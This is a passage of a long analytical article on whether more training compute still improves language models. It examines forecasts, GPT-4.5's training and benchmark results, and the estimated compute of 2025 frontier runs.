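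Insiders acknowledged the shortage of data. Aschenbrenner estimated that Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, contains about 30 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. To train on as many tokens as the Chinchilla formula recommends, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would need about two and a half passes through that text, and a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need about nine. Aschenbrenner cited research in which repeated text loses its value very fast after 16 passes. He wrote that without something new "we'd plateau", but he expected the companies to find a solution, such as text written by models or reinforcement learning, and quoted Amodei's guess that data "will not be a blocker".

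Sutskever and Aschenbrenner roughly agreed on the premise and the remedy, but differed on how soon they expected the remedy to work. Sutskever would be wrong if a frontier developer kept scaling up the old method on human text and kept getting the same gains as before. Because he gave no date, it could take several years to show that he was wrong.

### Usefulness: most of the predictions, and the hardest to check

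Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would give models able to "outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field", and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He acknowledged that the data could run out, the trends could break, or companies could fail to turn expert chatbots into systems that work as expert colleagues. If AI researchers still do most of their own work at the end of 2027, that will count against his forecast, although he called the outcome plausible rather than certain. Within two months, Trent Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the argument rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

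Even a clear disappointment from a large run would not have weakened this forecast much, because a good part of the expected gain came from what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which includes post-training, tools and letting the model think for longer. He noted that in the board game Hex, about 16 times more compute during play could replace about ten times more in training. If language models behaved similarly, letting them think for 10,000 times longer might help as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. He thought a drop-in remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better".

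He did make one prediction that people could check early. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within "the next generation or two". The best model then scored about 60 per cent, and people with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 80.

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* also has dated milestones: an AI that codes better than any human in the first quarter of 2027, one that outperforms human AI researchers in the third quarter, and superintelligence in the fourth. Other well-known statements were less precise. The following table includes statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised deep learning.

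| Who and when | Prediction | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | A language model that gets this right |
| Marcus, early 2024 | The year would bring "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5" | A GPT-5 released in 2024 that impressed people |
| Altman, spring 2024 | GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT-4" | A GPT-5 that is only a little better, on a test he did not name |
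| Amodei, June 2024 | A good chance, by about 2027, of models "better than most humans at most things" | No such model by then, on some agreed list of things |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything | A hundredfold run that did |

LeCun's prediction is the easiest to check, and it was wrong. By 2023, chatbots trained on text answered such questions correctly. His more general view, that large language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, is much harder to test, because a model could pass any number of exams without being a step towards human-level AI.

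Marcus and Altman made opposite predictions about GPT-5. Marcus was right that it would not be released in 2024. But OpenAI chooses which model to call GPT-5, so it could make Altman's prediction come true by waiting until it had a good enough model. The name also didn't commit OpenAI to a particular amount of compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so neither prediction was a test of a large run.

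Sutskever's later remark is the only one in the table that mentions a hundredfold increase in scale. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an "age of research", with bigger computers. He said a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. Although he doubts the current approach, in the same interview he gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. LeCun also doubts the current approach, and Marcus has said for years that deep learning alone will not be enough, but people who quote all three together as sceptics of AI wrongly attribute a long timeline to Sutskever.

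The generalists' predictions about ability were the easiest to check, because the tournament asked about specific tests. Superforecasters gave a 9.3 per cent chance to the score that models went on to reach on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and 7.2 per cent to the score they reached on MMLU. AI experts gave 21.4 and 25 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports averages over four such questions of 9.7 per cent for superforecasters and 24.6 per cent for experts. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally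 accurate, and most individuals did worse than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

LEAP's experts repeated the mistake three years later. Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, so the score is noisy, but it still reached the level forecast for 2030 five years early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts in the panel's first waves had mostly fallen "far short" of what the leaders of AI companies were saying.

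### No question isolated the returns

A benchmark forecast covers every way of raising the score. If GPT-5.2 did better than the panel expected, the cause could have been a bigger run, better data, reinforcement learning or longer thinking, and the forecasters did not have to say which they were counting on. Neither the tournament nor the panel seems to have included a question on how much better a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute would be, which is the question that matters here. LEAP's fourth wave covered coding scores, data centres, hiring and company valuations. Its eighth, in spring 2026, covered AGI and the length of task that AI can complete.

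The tournament teams discussed whether scaling laws would hold. Hadshar lists "scaling laws may hold" among their arguments for expecting advanced AI, and "scaling laws may not hold" among the arguments against. But the teams folded these arguments into forecasts about AGI, which varied widely and for many reasons. Superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1 per cent chance and AI experts gave it 9 per cent, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Only five AI experts answered, and the question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

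The superforecasters' views on returns can be seen indirectly through Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs and then calculates when somebody will be able to afford it. The model's median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's default inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. The largest cause of the difference was the assumed growth in spending, which was 34 to 91 per cent a year for Epoch AI and 6 to 11 per cent for the superforecasters.

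But the model still produced a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 from the superforecasters' inputs, whereas the superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent when asked directly. Slow spending can't explain that gap, because the 53 per cent already allows for it. They must have rejected something else in the model, and its reliance on scaling laws is an obvious candidate, though not the only one. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent, and someone could expect scaling to work well and still think that factories, laws and habits would keep growth below that. The same superforecasters gave a higher chance, 13 per cent, to AGI by 2070.

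In *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, Metaculus asks how large the largest training run will be before the world economy first grows by more than 30 per cent in a year. The median answer was 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 260,000 times GPT-4's compute. The range covers ten orders of magnitude, and even the bottom is about 2,000 times GPT-4's compute. Someone who holds the median view doesn't expect runs at ten or a hundred times GPT-4's compute to bring such growth, and so would learn little from them.

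The Forecasting Research Institute also looked directly for questions that would make the two sides converge. For its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI searched for events before 2030 that would most change their beliefs about the chance of an existential catastrophe. That chance depends on much besides the returns to compute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of argument in the original tournament had not materially changed either side's views. Nobody in either exercise had put a number on how good a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have to be.

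## What did GPT-4.5 show, and why did it disappoint?

GPT-4.5 was the closest to a clean test of a larger pretraining run. OpenAI trained it with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and gave it no reasoning RL, so its gains had to come from scale, better data and methods, and ordinary post-training. When it came out in February 2025, many people concluded that tenfold compute no longer improved models much. Others thought it had improved about as much as expected from the trend. Both sides had the same scores and disagreed mostly about which older model to compare it with.

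### The Orion reports

In November 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati of The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's underlying models were improving more slowly, even as ChatGPT's audience grew rapidly. The report concerned a model that OpenAI called Orion internally. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was notably smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better with language but not consistently better at programming. OpenAI had trained it partly on text written by GPT-4 and by its first reasoning model, o1, and one employee warned that Orion might resemble those older models.

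The same month, Bloomberg reported (in an article republished by NDTV) that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September. Two anonymous people said the model had missed the company's desired performance and had done badly in late summer on coding questions unlike those in its training data. They blamed this partly on a shortage of code to train on. They did not consider Orion as big a step up from OpenAI's existing models as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5.

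Bloomberg's sources described similar shortfalls at Google and Anthropic. They said that a coming version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor by less than expected for its size and cost. Google replied that it was pleased with its progress. On a podcast that week, Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

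The Information's report compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the comparison shows little about what a tenfold increase should bring. Bloomberg's comparison, with the half-step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, is fairer, and the sources said Orion fell short of that too. But they were comparing Orion with OpenAI's existing models, which by then included GPT-4o, and OpenAI was still months from finishing Orion's post-training.

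### Release, price and withdrawal

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its "last non-chain-of-thought model", according to the text preserved by Thompson, who keeps a public timeline of GPT models. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February as a research preview, first to subscribers paying $200 a month and to developers using the API, the service through which other companies' programs can call a model for a per-token fee.

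Altman acknowledged GPT-4.5's limits at launch. In a message reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025), he called it "a giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks", but said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI also didn't have enough chips to offer it to ordinary subscribers right away.

GPT-4.5's API price was $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times for output. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) reports paying $2.11 for a summary of a long forum discussion, which would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices. GPT-4.5 was also slow, taking 112 seconds to produce a simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

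The 30-fold difference in input price is less damning than it sounds. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4 was also very expensive at first. Its basic version cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and the version that could read longer documents cost twice as much. GPT-4.5 launched at 2.5 times the basic version's original price. The rest of the gap came from OpenAI's cuts to the price of its standard model, twelvefold for input and sixfold for output in under two years. GPT-4.5 had not yet had any such cuts.

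OpenAI warned on launch day that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, and Altman said customers then emailed him with unusual passion, asking the company to keep it. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from the API anyway. ChatGPT's website later dropped it from the model menu too, according to a link in Gwern's *'GPT-4.5' directory*. The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI, which was short of chips, saw better uses for them. It is weaker evidence about returns from scaling, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still not be worth 15 to 30 times the price to most customers.

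### OpenAI's account of the run

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. The closest it came was in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, which described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x" (OpenAI, 2025). This could mean ten times the compute, or a smaller increase combined with better methods. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access, took GPT-4.5 to have used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips used and the length of the run imply between 6 and 27 times GPT-4's compute, if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

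OpenAI began the same sentence of the system card by stating that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", and added that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and other reasoning systems on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI deleted the statement about frontier models from a later version. Mowshowitz objected to the statement because some of the company's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. He wanted OpenAI to treat any model trained with more compute than its predecessors as a frontier model.

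OpenAI was more confident in its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). It wrote that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", and said that the model had broader knowledge, understood users' intentions better and hallucinated less, meaning that it presented fewer false statements as fact.

Members of the training team discussed the run in a video in April 2025. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations, they had started about two years earlier, aiming to make a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, and the project took hundreds of people. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that they had to spread the run over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. For part of the run, the team was also chasing errors that looked unrelated to each other. Nearly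 all of them came from one rare bug in the summing function of PyTorch, the standard software library for training models. That explanation had received the fewest votes when the engineers voted on the likely cause.

The team judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out text, in particular OpenAI's own code, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Neither account of the discussion gives a predicted or final loss, so readers can't check whether the run matched the scaling law. One team member said that some changes made during the run had worked "better than anticipated", and another that "scaling laws keep going and probably keep going for a long time". Both remarks are consistent with a run that finished at or below its predicted loss, but they don't establish that it did. OpenAI did not publish a series of loss figures for its base models until Pachocki's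 *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Gwern's strict standard counts only an unexpectedly high loss against the scaling law, and nothing public in 2025 showed one. People were disappointed by how poorly loss translated into useful ability.

The team did agree with the leaks about data. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one of them said, and they estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less from each piece of data than people do. But a general shortage of text explains little of the disappointment, at least by the published Chinchilla formula. Lambert guessed, with wide error bars, that OpenAI had used five times GPT-4's parameters but only twice its text. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at 280 billion parameters in use for each token and 13 trillion tokens of text. With those numbers, the formula predicts that the run would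 remove 27 per cent of the reducible loss, compared with 30 per cent if the same tenfold increase in compute had been split optimally between parameters and text. A shortage of code could still explain weak coding, because the formula predicts only average loss.

### The scores

OpenAI's launch post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Four of the benchmarks in the table below are new here.

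- AIME 2024 is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with 30 problems in all.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults from open-source software projects. The model has to fix the code without seeing the tests that will check its work.
- SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs that clients had paid for.
- SimpleQA asks short factual questions chosen to be hard for models.

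| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | +17.8 | −8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | +27.4 | −50.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | +7.3 | −23.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | +9.3 | +21.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | +24.3 | +47.5 |

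GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table. The gains were large in science, maths and factual knowledge, and modest in coding. On AIME, it solved 11 of the 30 problems, while GPT-4o averaged fewer than three. Someone who looked only at SWE-bench would see a seven-point gain from a model that cost 30 times as much.

GPT-4.5 was far behind o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in maths but far ahead on facts. In coding, it was well behind at repairing open-source projects but well ahead on freelance jobs. On Aider, an outside programming benchmark, Willison reports 45 per cent for GPT-4.5, 23 for GPT-4o and 60 for o3-mini. METR tested an early version and estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about 30 minutes with 50 per cent reliability, which put it between GPT-4o and o1.

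These results also partly contradict the leaks. The model had reportedly not been consistently better at programming, but by its release it scored higher than GPT-4o on all three coding benchmarks. Months of post-training may explain the change, or the earlier tests may have been harder for it.

GPT-4.5 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, as OpenAI claimed, because it knew more. It gave a false answer to 37.1 per cent of the questions, down from 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o. One would expect a model with many more parameters to store more facts. But GPT-4.5 was no better than GPT-4o at recognising what it didn't know, and it answered 99.6 per cent of the questions. Of the questions that each model failed to get right, GPT-4.5 gave a wrong answer to 99 per cent and o1 to 83 per cent, and they declined to answer the rest.

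By then, some older tests were no longer useful because models already scored near the maximum. On the English version of the exam benchmark MMLU, GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 89.6. A large improvement in ability would have raised the score little more than a small one.

### The reception

Karpathy published the most influential review. He had looked forward to GPT-4.5 for two years as a qualitative measure of how much models improve from more pretraining compute alone, according to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*, a repost of a VentureBeat article. He found that "everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", but in ways that were hard to point to. He did not expect the model to advance the state of the art in maths or code, where reasoning matters most.

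The step also felt familiar to him. In 2023 he had joined a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5, and good examples had been hard to find then too. Chow and Gross-Whitaker (2025), in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, remember GPT-4's arrival differently. They recall that it overtook GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks and that OpenAI's launch demonstration showed it turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. Some users had quickly collected trick questions that GPT-4 could answer and GPT-3.5 could not. Nobody seems to have circulated a comparable collection for GPT-4.5.

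Karpathy then posted five pairs of answers to writing prompts on the social network X, each with one answer by GPT-4.5 and one by GPT-4o, and asked readers which they preferred. GPT-4o won four of the five. In three of those, GPT-4.5 received 35 or 36 per cent of the votes, according to Investing.com. The result surprised Karpathy, who had found GPT-4.5's writing better in subtle ways. Fans of the model blamed the voters' taste. Mowshowitz liked GPT-4.5, but he agreed with the majority on all but one pair when he judged them. He called the result "super disappointing".

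Five prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and OpenAI's testers had preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of request. The podcaster Nathan Labenz noted that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. In chess-style Elo ratings, a 70 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, 63 per cent to about 92 and 57 per cent to about 49. By this measure, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was between a third and two-thirds as big as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

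The press and the critics were harsher. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported for Fortune that GPT-4.5's capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors' models. An anonymous expert told Ars Technica that the model was a "lemon", and Gary Marcus called it a "nothingburger", as Futurism reported. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) called the model a significant step forward, but said that bigger pretraining runs now faced enormous costs, scarce data and diminishing returns.

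Lambert's view carries more weight than most because he had expected to be impressed. He wrote that scaling to this size "did NOT make a clear jump" in the capabilities people were measuring, and that he almost owed his readers an apology for predicting obvious gains. He still did not think scaling was dead. He called the model "ahead of its time" because companies could not yet serve such a big model at a reasonable price, and he expected its real value to appear once OpenAI combined it with reasoning and other techniques. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of its few enthusiastic reviewers, said much the same. OpenAI never released a reasoning version, probably because it had too little time and compute to post-train a model that size.

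Part of the disappointment came from expectations that were not based on scaling laws. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably began GPT-4.5 as an attempt at GPT-5. Mowshowitz had "no doubt" that the company had hoped for much more, and rejected the idea that it had aimed only for better style.

### Which comparison is fair?

People who say that ten times the compute brought little improvement usually compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, o3-mini, or both. The o3-mini comparison is the most damaging, since Chow and Gross-Whitaker put that model's price at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. It shows that in early 2025 a company that wanted better maths scores should have spent its next dollar on reasoning RL. It doesn't show what a dollar of pretraining bought, because o3-mini improved by a different method. The SimpleQA row, where o3-mini answered 15 per cent of the questions correctly, also shows that reasoning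 RL didn't give a small model the knowledge of a large one. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expected the balance to shift back to pretraining. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he wrote that pretraining was on hold only until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

GPT-4o is a better comparison, because it went through similar post-training and did not reason at length. But OpenAI had been improving it until shortly before GPT-4.5's release, and Chow and Gross-Whitaker argue that better data and post-training had allowed models like it to match or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of the size. The releases between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 had already given users much of the improvement, so the further gain from GPT-4.5 looked small.

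Sceptics can reasonably reply that OpenAI could also use those two years of better methods on GPT-4.5. If it did, the methods cancel out, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is the whole gain from the extra compute.

The reply would be decisive if the two models differed only in compute, and by a factor of ten, but neither is certain. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-4o used between one and three times as much as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 used only about three to ten times as much as GPT-4o. For a threefold increase, the Chinchilla formula predicts a 17 per cent fall in reducible loss, a little over half the fall it predicts for a tenfold increase. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o partly on Orion's output, a technique called distillation. In that case GPT-4o already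 had some of the gains from the large run, and comparing it with GPT-4.5 would understate those gains. He adds that a small model is faster to experiment on, so its post-training can go through more rounds of improvement.

Even with these handicaps, the table shows that GPT-4.5 quadrupled GPT-4o's score in maths and cut the number of wrong or missing answers by nearly 40 per cent in both science and factual knowledge. These results do not support the claim that the extra compute made little difference. The claim fits better for coding, where the gains were seven and nine points, and for ordinary users, whose questions GPT-4o could mostly answer already.

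Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4, as its defenders prefer to do, overstates the returns to compute, because other things also improved in the two years between them. OpenAI's launch post has no scores for GPT-4, but the 2023 GPQA paper reported 39 per cent for GPT-4 and 28 per cent for GPT-3.5, on a test where guessing would earn 25 per cent. GPT-4.5 was thus 32 points above GPT-4, which was only 11 points above GPT-3.5. The test conditions were not identical, and a model near the guessing level has to improve a good deal before its score moves much. More importantly, GPT-4o had already gained 15 of those 32 points without a tenfold increase in compute. Defenders also say that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, but the software that lets a model open files and run code had improved greatly in the meantime.

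Chow and Gross-Whitaker tried to get around this problem by using models from another company, Meta. It released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since methods had little time to improve between them, differences in their scores should mostly reflect differences in compute. Chow and Gross-Whitaker fitted a trend to these models, extended it to their estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend line. They didn't have to extend it very far, since they estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly seven times as much compute as the largest Llama 3 model, which used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, which could have lifted it to the line even if its base model was below it. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar objection, that nobody can be sure without access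 to the base models. The result is evidence against a collapse in returns, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

The defenders' last argument is that GPT-4.5's name fits OpenAI's old standard, by which ten times the compute should give half a version. The name proves nothing, because OpenAI announced it after seeing the results. The arithmetic is a stronger argument, though it leaves out improvements in method. If better methods triple effective compute each year, GPT-4.5 had about 85 times GPT-4's effective compute, and GPT-4 had about 1,500 times GPT-3's. Measured in tenfold steps, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about 60 per cent as long as the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

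Users who expected GPT-4.5 to feel as new as GPT-4 had after GPT-3 were therefore expecting too much. It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 delivered the 60 per cent, because the benchmarks that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 left little room for higher scores by 2025, and those that separated GPT-4 from GPT-4.5 were too hard for GPT-3. OpenAI could have provided a much better comparison by training a model with GPT-4's compute but GPT-4.5's methods and post-training. It published no such comparison with the release, though its team said in April 2025 that retraining GPT-4 would by then take far fewer people than it first did.

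## Why did most leading models of 2025 use less compute than expected?

Compute in the largest known training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. A model that kept to that trend after GPT-4 would have used 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2025, but most of the leading models released by then had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. Many people concluded that companies had tried much bigger runs and found that they were not worthwhile. To check this, one would need to know which runs took place and how big they were, which companies rarely disclosed. GPT-4.5 was one of the few large runs of 2025 that outsiders can identify.

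### How outsiders estimate the size of a run

According to *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of models, the preferred way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six (C = 6ND). For a mixture-of-experts model, Epoch AI counts only the parameters used for each token. Meta announced 288 billion of these for Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, and trained the Llama 4 family on about 30 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Behemoth.

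Most companies publish neither number. For their models, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the maximum speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

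Epoch AI estimated the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another group's estimate. It thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The middle of its ranges is about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days, or 6.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times GPT-4's compute.

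Epoch AI also estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from its benchmark scores and got 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's. Because this method infers compute from performance, it can't measure returns on its own. Comparing the result with the hardware estimate is mildly informative, though, since GPT-4.5 scored like a model with about a quarter of the compute it probably had. Perhaps the extra compute improved performance less than usual. But the method can be off by a factor of five, and the gap is only twofold at the low end of the hardware estimate. Chow and Gross-Whitaker found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend, but they compared it only with Llama 3 models. Epoch AI used a stricter standard by including more efficient models.

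Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, with 90 per cent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its guide lists GPT-4 as an example of the weakest grade because the estimate relies on second-hand reports. A factor of 31 gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, much wider than the leaked details suggest. Transformer cites a leak of about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, running for 90 to 100 days, which gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a plausible utilisation of one third. Still, any error in GPT-4's figure affects every comparison with it.

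### The runs of 2025

The estimates below are Epoch AI's, except that the range for GPT-4.5 assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 6 to 27 | Estimated chips and duration |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Chips, duration and xAI's statements |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025, never released | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (preliminary) | 2.5 | Parameters and tokens |
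| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Grok 3's resources and assumptions about the increase |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unknown, very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | No estimate |

Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times as much training compute, which matches a trend of fivefold growth a year. The largest known run was therefore still on trend in February 2025, but the companies with the best models were mostly training them with far less compute. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May, may have come closer than most, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or seven times GPT-4's compute.

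After Grok 3, the largest runs also used less compute than expected. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would finish by May 2025, but the largest known run that year was about half that size. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

The estimate that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates, largely from vague statements by xAI, that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours, the chips would have had to run at 56 per cent of their usual maximum speed, which is above the normal range. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, or the estimate of either compute or H100-hours may be wrong. Transformer mentions other estimates closer to 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as suggestions that xAI had reached 10²⁷, which it considers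 dubious.

### What the other runs delivered

Grok 3 is the model most comparable to GPT-4.5. xAI trained it with about 15 times the compute of Grok 2, which had come out only six months earlier, so methods had less time to change than between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. By xAI's own figures, Grok 2 scored 56 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA, and Grok 3 scored 75 per cent without extended reasoning. That gain of 19 points is close to GPT-4.5's lead of 18 over GPT-4o. xAI was a young company whose methods were still catching up, so compute doesn't explain the whole gain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger runs had stopped producing better models.

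Grok 4 adds less evidence about pretraining. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining and that the additional compute went into reasoning RL. If so, the two models share a single large pretraining run. The publication Transformer instead describes Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any previous model, and reports that it was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

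Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". On this view, xAI's competitors got similar results from less compute because they had better methods. The gap in methods could plausibly be large enough to explain the gap in compute. If methods improve threefold a year, a company a year behind needs three times the compute to get the same results.

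Meta trained Behemoth with only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The Chinchilla formula predicts that an increase this small would lower reducible loss by only 5 per cent. Epoch AI noted that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies, and Meta first postponed its release and then shelved it. People often count Behemoth among the failures of scaling. Its results reflect badly on Meta's methods, but they are not evidence about how much a model would improve with ten times the compute.

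The most encouraging result for pretraining came from Google. Oriol Vinyals, then a leader of the Gemini project, attributed Gemini 3's gains to better pretraining and post-training, and said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Palazzolo reported in The Information that the gains came from pretraining in particular. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 152.0, though the margins of error overlap.

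However, Google published neither Gemini 3's size nor its training compute, and the gain could have come from better training text or a better model design. The model is therefore good evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains, but it can't be used to estimate the returns to a larger run.

### GPT-5, the scale-up that did not happen

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its name raised expectations. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that GPT-2 astounded people by writing coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 was the first to be useful, and GPT-4 did things like acing a bar exam. He called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence" but a giant leap for normal people. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models with a router, a program that decided which requests needed reasoning, so many people who had never selected a reasoning model now got one automatically.

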